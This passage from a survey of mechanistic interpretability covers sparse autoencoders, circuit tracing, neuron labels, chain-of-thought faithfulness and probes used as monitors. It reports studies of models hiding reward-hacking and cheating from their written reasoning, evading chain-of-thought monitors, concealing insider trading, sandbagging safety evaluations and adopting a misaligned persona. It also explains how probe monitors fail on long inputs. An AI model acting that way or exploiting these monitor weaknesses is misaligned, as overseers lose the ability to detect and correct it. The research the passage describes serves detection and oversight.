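A feature can also split into several when the dictionary is larger. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, one feature covered base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text. Both descriptions are reasonable, and which one researchers get depends on the dictionary size they choose. The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with different starting weights on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them were shared between runs.

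Reconstructing the activations also loses information. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features in 2024, the model's performance dropped to that of one trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. The interpretability researcher Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that common ways of reporting this drop make it look much smaller. One popular score compares the increase in loss from reconstructing the activations with the increase from deleting them. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 with reconstruction and to 10 with deletion, the score is 95%, although an increase of 0.4 could undo years of progress. Bushnaq adds that an autoencoder might capture only half or a tenth of the features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

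*StefanHex's Shortform* describes an informal test in which plain clustering, which sorts activations into groups of similar ones, accounted for roughly as much of the variation in activations as ordinary sparse autoencoders did. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, and the features often scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models. A good score on such a test may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

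For many people, the most damaging result for sparse autoencoders came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Its interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The tests included prompts unlike the training examples, such as jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. A simple probe trained on the full activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single sparse autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse, so the reconstructions had lost information relevant to the task. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

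*Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on a rap about the field, mentions a similarly embarrassing result in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts.

Researchers have since fixed some of this. Bart Bussmann and colleagues built autoencoders in which the first few features, and then progressively larger groups, each have to reconstruct the activation on their own. This discourages specialised features from absorbing general ones. Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported in 2025 that, with suitable design choices, the features from two runs could match with an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. That is much better than the 30% figure, though the two measures differ. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, now lists dictionaries for Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and several Qwen models.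 Google DeepMind trained the Gemma 3 dictionaries itself.

Sparse autoencoders can also find features nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the retrained model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers looked for features that had become more active in models like this one, and found one that they interpreted as a misaligned persona. Steering towards it made the bad behaviour worse, and steering away suppressed it. So a dictionary can be very useful without being a complete list of the network's parts, but it gives much weaker evidence that something is absent than that something is present.

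### Taking apart the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in an activation but not the machinery that produced it. Some researchers therefore try to divide up the weights themselves. In the version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, each table of weights W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along v_c and writes a proportional amount along u_c. The table can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces.

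For each input x, a small network gives every piece an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. The training program multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 is unchanged and one with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, the output to stay nearly the same under this random scaling, and the importances to be as small as possible. This is stricter than deleting all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once, because the output must also stay nearly the same when some of them are partly present. Random trials could still miss a rare combination of scalings that changes the output.

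In a toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method recovered one piece for each feature, which the researchers could confirm because they knew the features in advance. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs later extended the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and found pieces of GPT-2 small that correspond to golf and basketball. A few recognisable pieces are far from a full account of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the largest K2 model.

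The approach is attractive because the pieces have to add up to the actual network. If the sum is exact, then in principle no part of the computation is left out as reconstruction error.

### Cammarata's return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons because they had misread the evidence. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

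His main example is the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times and decided that the neuron was detecting a single thing, a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because people can usually find something that two pictures share if they look long enough. But the V shape may not fully explain the neuron's behaviour. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. It would help to know how strongly the neuron responds to a plain V compared with a cat.

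Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 to its design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but he reports that 99–100% are easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. This is good evidence that architecture makes a large difference, but it does not show that the original's neurons were clean, because the improved version is a newly trained network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) had used sparse autoencoders on the original's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent in individual neurons.

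To explain the neurons that still seem to have several meanings, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Presumably, once the neuron's output had become useful for "diy", training could lower the loss by making the same neuron respond to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair. Superposition would instead put things together because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

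He suggests that people also describe neurons in the wrong terms, by looking for nouns. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him describing a neuron as "less about what it sees than about what it does to the flow". One neuron in a frontier model fired on "pr", some Bengali text and scrambled-looking strings in web addresses, and he thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings, he found words with "pr" in them.

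### What the percentages count

Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, are that about 90% of neurons have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The Qwen figures count "poles" rather than neurons. Many recent models use neurons with two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and add the following to the residual stream:

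swish(g · x) × (u · x) × w

The swish function is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add its output direction w or the opposite, −w. Cammarata treats these two poles as separate units, so a neuron that did one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles.

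Neither 70% nor 90% is directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the tests measured different things. The blogger thezvi makes this point about the 90% figure in *I Can See Everything*. The old test required a short automated explanation to capture more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation, including its weak responses. Under the new one, a neuron passes if it has one main job, even if that job has offshoots. The GPT-2 XL result does at least come from the same model as the 2023 figure, and with 500 neurons the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what another judge would count as one job.

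*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much that choice can matter. It uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's responses into separate conditions and group them by meaning. One version found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Those groups might be unrelated meanings, or they might be different examples of something broader.

Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that fires for shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, and suggests that all of them might come from Italy. The example supports Cammarata and the sceptics about equally well, because people may overlook a real connection between the inputs, but a clever enough observer can also invent one. A neuron's label therefore needs to predict its responses to examples that the observer has not seen.

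Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire tried to supply such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then checked whether the descriptions could predict how the neurons fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, cites their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. That makes it more reasonable to ignore weak responses when describing a neuron, although a small average increase in loss is compatible with large increases in unusual situations.

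The closest thing to an outside check so far comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme, though it is not a replication. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That is encouraging for tracing a particular answer, but a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times, which the 1% figure would not count.

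Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network even if Cammarata is right about neurons. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a residual stream with only 1,600 entries, so at most 1,600 of their output directions can be at right angles to one another. The rest have to overlap, even if each neuron has a clear function.

### From readable parts to a complete picture

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

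His more important objection would apply even if every label were right. As Hindustan Times reports it, understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, and a list of 307,200 labels does not describe what any of the pairs do. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. That seems plausible, but researchers have not yet shown it for a whole language model. Even the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would worry Hubinger, who made the same point about the last 5% of a network.

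Labels also depend on the text researchers used to find them. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If the sample had contained no tornadoes, researchers would have labelled it a Colorado neuron, and the label would have passed every test on text from the same source. This matters because one purpose of interpretability, as testingthewaters recalls, was to anticipate problems before they appear in use, including in models that nobody has built yet.

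## Tracing how a network computes an answer

A label such as "Colorado" describes when a neuron fires, not whether the network used that neuron to reach a particular answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A classifier trained on the activations might well detect Texas in the middle layers, but the model could still have got its answer from a memorised association between Dallas and Austin, without using the information about Texas. To find out, researchers have to change the representation of Texas and see whether the answer changes.

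### Activation patching

The simplest way to do this uses two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", for which the right answer is Sacramento.
3. Run the Oakland prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the Dallas run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
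4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards "Austin".

Let F be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the typical measure as the change in F that the patch produces. Dividing it by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives a normalised effect:

effect = (F_patched − F_Oakland) / (F_Dallas − F_Oakland)

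An attention layer contains several units called heads, each with its own match scores. Suppose F is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −3 on the Oakland prompt, a difference of 7. If overwriting one head's output raises F from −3 to 2.6, the effect is 5.6/7, or 0.8. A patch that raises F only to −2.3 has an effect of 0.1.

Some patches have an effect of 1 for trivial reasons. Copying the whole activation at the city's position before the first layer turns the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt, and copying the activation at the last position after the last layer copies the answer. The useful patches are in the layers between, where the effect fades at the city's position and grows at the last position. The heads that move this information from one position to the other are candidates for part of a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation.

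The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so a component that responds to the word "capital" will activate about equally on both, and patching it will do little even if the answer depends on it. Lan and colleagues also warn that switching from scores to probabilities can change which components rank highest, and that a poorly chosen second prompt can push activations into unusual states and produce spurious effects.

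### Attribution graphs

Patching a whole attention head or layer is crude, because each does many jobs. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced Anthropic's method for tracing how individual features affect one another. They first build a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the same activation. Its features can therefore serve as steps in a computation. In Anthropic's version, a feature at one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

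a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{m→ℓ} a_m, summed over all layers m up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

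The replacement model is not very accurate on its own. For an 18-layer test model, its top choice of next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt they study. This version copies the original's attention patterns and adds an error term wherever the transcoders' output is wrong. The error terms guarantee that it gives the original's answer, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

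The attribution graph maps this local version. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's strength times the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example (with invented numbers), a "say Austin" feature with an input of 5 might receive 2.5 from Texas features, 1.5 from "say a capital" features, 0.5 from Dallas features and 0.5 from error terms. Nobody can trace the 0.5 from error terms any further back, because error terms have no incoming edges.

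A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program prunes it by estimating each node's influence on the answer and discarding the nodes with little influence. To estimate a node's influence, the program rescales the edge weights, multiplies them along each path from the node to the output, and adds the products. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

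### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the Dallas prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then activate "say Austin" features. There are also direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut. The researchers then intervened in Haiku itself:

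| Change inside Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken, and Texas features barely change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features from the Oakland prompt | The model answers "Sacramento" |

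The last result is the most convincing, because the prompt still mentions Dallas and the shortcut presumably still pushes the answer towards Austin. The researchers also chose their groups of features before measuring the effects. But the interventions were strong, setting whole groups to negative multiples of their usual values. They show that Haiku uses its representation of Texas, but not how much the answer normally depends on that representation and how much on the shortcut.

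Ameisen and colleagues found a similar mixture when Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph identified the right part of the network, but the explanation was not precise enough to predict both answers.

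### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter and describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The amount left unexplained varies from prompt to prompt. For one graph of the 18-layer model, a strict score that rewards complete explanations was 0.61, and a more lenient score that gives partial credit was 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72. However, when they made the same change in the local version and the original model, the results diverged more and more over later layers.

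Error terms can also hide the whole computation. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoders had probably been trained on little text like this. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because unusual inputs are often the ones people most need to understand.

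Fixing the attention patterns causes a different problem. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the "B" in the list of options, but it could not explain why the model attended to that option rather than the others. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, largely filled this gap a few months later. A head's match score depends on the activations at two positions, so they wrote each activation as a sum of features and split the score into contributions from pairs of features:

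score = Σ q_i · W k_j, summed over all pairs (i, j)

Here q_i is a feature's contribution at the position doing the attending, k_j is a feature's contribution at the position attended to, and W comes from the head's weights. Bias and error terms make up the rest. On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features at 1945. The researchers checked this by suppressing those features at 1945 and adding them to the wrong options. The method doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions.

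Tracing long reasoning is still mostly impractical. When Anthropic announced the original method, it said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features, but its tests cover only two-step factual questions in one small model.

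Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets outsiders try the method on open models. One finding they have checked concerns planning in rhyming poems. Before writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the preceding line break, and changing those features changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues saw such features in about half of the poems they examined. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports independent verification of planning in open models, but only steering through transcoder features worked, while six standard steering methods failed. A finding that only one kind of tool can detect deserves some caution, although transcoders may simply be better for this purpose.

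Other results from 2026 are mixed. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) first studied how a model writes sentences of a requested length, then found that the model used the same countdown mechanism in many other tasks. Explanations that carry over like this would save researchers a lot of work. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used graphs to study 57 mistakes by Qwen3 models in instruction following, coding and mathematics. It found some regularities across layers, but the shapes of the graphs did not divide the mistakes into clearly distinct types.

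### Training a model to be easier to trace

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

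The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right choice a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary, dense model with the same pre-training loss.

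One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

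A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high enough average indicates a list within a list. Two open brackets would average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability, which the researchers had not taken apart, made the same mistake. This is an impressive result, because an account of how one model handled ordinary lists predicted a failure in a different setting that also occurred in other models.

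Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. Making them larger helps, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The team also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. This is a preliminary result on simple tasks.

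### When a circuit is a good explanation

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by comparing it with the full model. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F(X) the performance on the task when only the parts in X are working. M∖K is the model without the parts in K.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
- **Completeness:** removing any set of parts K from the circuit has about the same result as removing it from the model, so F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K).
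- **Minimality:** the circuit has no spare parts, so removing any one of them makes the match with the model worse.

A circuit can pass two of these tests and still be misleading. Suppose head A moves the name of a city to the end of the prompt, and the model scores 4. Head B does nothing while A is working but takes over if A is missing, and the model then scores 3.8. A circuit containing only A is faithful and minimal but not complete, because removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0 and the model's only to 3.8. Deleting A therefore wouldn't get rid of the behaviour, and the small drop in score would wrongly suggest that A hardly matters.

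Real models appear to have backups like this. Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku copies "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt", and had to alter roughly 3–10% of its attention heads to stop the copying. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that later heads had been compensating. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an AI agent studying addition in Llama 3 8B likewise proposed that one head was a backup for moving the third number. Gao and colleagues checked for backups by deleting their circuits from the full models, and performance fell severely. That rules out a backup for the whole circuit, but not backups for smaller parts of it.

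Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a network that has to detect when exactly one of two statements is true could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could instead check whether the first is true without the second or the second is true without the first. The two methods agree in all four possible cases. If a network contained both, a researcher could find one, show that it was faithful and minimal, and stop looking before finding the other.

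Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed so much that they could not be compared.

### Stricter definitions and outside checks

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the same steps. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. The two ways of detecting one true statement are therefore different explanations, even though their outputs agree. The range matters because an explanation that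 matches the model throughout the tested range, D₀, may fail in D₁.

Checking the steps requires translating activations into the terms of the explanation, and a flexible enough translation can carry out the steps itself. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed this in 2025 with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. When the translation was complicated enough, the models' activations matched perfectly, under intervention, the steps of an algorithm for the task. As with the sparse autoencoders that scored well on random networks, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how a network works unless the same method fails on an untrained network.

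Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, such an explanation is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, gives the causal steps leading to the output, and could be shown to be wrong. The account of the Dallas prompt is a reasonable but partial attempt at this. A list of the most important words in the prompt would not qualify, because it leaves out the causal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

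Lan and colleagues want the field to develop standards that an auditor could apply. Their suggestions include testing methods on random networks, trying several sets of prompts, reporting failures, and confirming claims by intervention. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications and negative results, and a system for tracking which claims depend on which evidence. They don't want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct. That seems wise, because a misleading circuit can pass many of the tests described above.

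Auditors would also need access to the models. Gao and colleagues released the weights and circuits of the sparse models they studied, so anyone can repeat the deletions. Nobody outside Anthropic can run such tests on the Dallas circuit in Haiku, because its weights are private.

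## Reading what a model represents: written reasoning, probes and text decoders

Tracing how Haiku answered one short prompt can take hours, so nobody could use circuits to monitor an agent that writes thousands of words a day. Several faster methods show what a model represents at a given moment, but less about how it uses that information. The simplest is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The others work from activations. A probe tests for one chosen property, the Jacobian lens produces a list of words, and text decoders produce whole sentences.

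### Why written reasoning is informative

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Attention gives each layer access to earlier positions, but only to what the layers below it computed there. A result that first appears in the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only if the model writes it down. Counting each layer as one step, the largest K2 model has 61 steps for an immediate answer. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can carry out up to 61,000 steps in a row.

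When a task needs more steps than a model's layers provide, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, where a person or another model can read them. On an easier task, the model can work out the answer internally, and the text may be only a plausible justification. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments but made the misbehaviour harder to carry out, and the models then exposed their reasoning. They could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

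This is why researchers distinguish the faithfulness of written reasoning from its monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it matches what caused the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect something specific, such as cheating. Reasoning could leave out most of the causes of an answer and still reveal cheating.

### Measuring faithfulness with hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If a model switches to A when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

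Some models would have switched anyway, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose each question has n options. Among the questions where the model didn't originally choose the hinted option, let p be the share where it switches to that option and q the share where it switches to some other one. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, then:

share of switches caused by the hint = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

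For example, suppose that on 100 questions with four options each, the model switches to the hinted option 50 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. Each remaining option gets an average of 5 switches, so about 5 of the 50 switches to the hinted option were probably chance. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 9 cases, the corrected score is 9/45, or 20%.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so about 39% of the time. Both did so less often on a harder set of questions. The researchers also trained models in environments with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

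A model can use a hint with almost no reasoning, so these experiments mostly measure text that the model didn't need to write to reach its answer. They are weak evidence about whether written reasoning would reveal a long plan that the model couldn't carry out without notes. They do show that a missing admission isn't evidence that the model did nothing wrong, and omission is the typical error when reading a model's written reasoning.

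### Written reasoning in more capable models

Neel Nanda considers written reasoning extremely useful for monitoring current models, but he doesn't expect this to last. A more capable model can do more before it has to write anything, so larger models may be able to complete the most worrying steps internally. He makes this argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited on the Jacobian lens.

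Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks they studied. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. It also found that developers could improve monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reaches the same ability by reasoning at length, although this takes more computation.

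Developers can also make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in 2025 for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. But reading the reasoning takes little extra computation, since the model has already produced the text.

### Probes

A probe doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. A linear probe gives each activation h a score s, then turns the score into a probability:

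s = w · h + b

P(property present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The list of weights w is a direction in activation space, and b sets how high an activation must score along it for the probe to predict the property. Training adjusts both so that examples with the property get high probabilities and the others get low ones. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it.

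The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. Suppose they average (0.1, 0, 0.35) on other text. A probe built from the difference, (0.7, 0, 0), ignores the third neuron because its average activation is the same for both kinds of text. A probe therefore depends as much on the examples without the property as on those with it.

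Good examples of a property like deception are hard to get, because a researcher has to know when a model is being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, avoided this problem by setting up the deception themselves. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, including hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

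The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. These are good results for such a simple method, particularly since the test scenarios differed from the training examples.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would cause trouble in a monitoring system. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, a probe that catches 95% of the deceptive ones would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that their probes' performance wasn't good enough for a robust defence.

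### Probes in production

Probes are attractive for large-scale monitoring mainly because they require little computation. The model has already computed the activation, and the probe adds only one multiplication per entry. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues found that probes could perform about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

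*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes built to detect people using the model for cyberattacks, and reports that existing designs performed badly when inputs were much longer than the training examples. A simplified calculation shows how averaging scores over a long prompt can hide a harmful request. Suppose the request takes up 50 tokens, each with a score of 4, while harmless tokens score 0 on average. The average score is 1 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but 0.01 in a prompt of 20,000. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the short prompt and miss the long one.

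Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens sets off the alarm 0.2% of the time, and one of 20,000 tokens 18% of the time. Kramár and colleagues developed designs that handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes. They got the best results for the compute used by combining probes with a language model as a second monitor. Google has since used such probes in public versions of Gemini.

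Probes don't always work on unfamiliar data. The earlier DeepMind probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect on jailbreaks unlike its training examples, but later ones struggled with even a change in length. A probe may detect something that accompanied the property in its training examples, such as an instruction to lie, rather than the property itself. The model may also represent the property in several ways, only one of which appeared in those examples. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of separate directions for cats as animals, as pets and as metaphors. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

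### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens has a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, so it needs no labelled examples. Each direction tends to make the model produce the corresponding token, either immediately or later on.

Suppose researchers change one entry of an activation at layer ℓ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, both at the same position t and at later positions t′. A table called the Jacobian records how fast every entry of the final activation changes with every entry of the earlier one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this table over 1,000 prompts and over all such pairs of positions:

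J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

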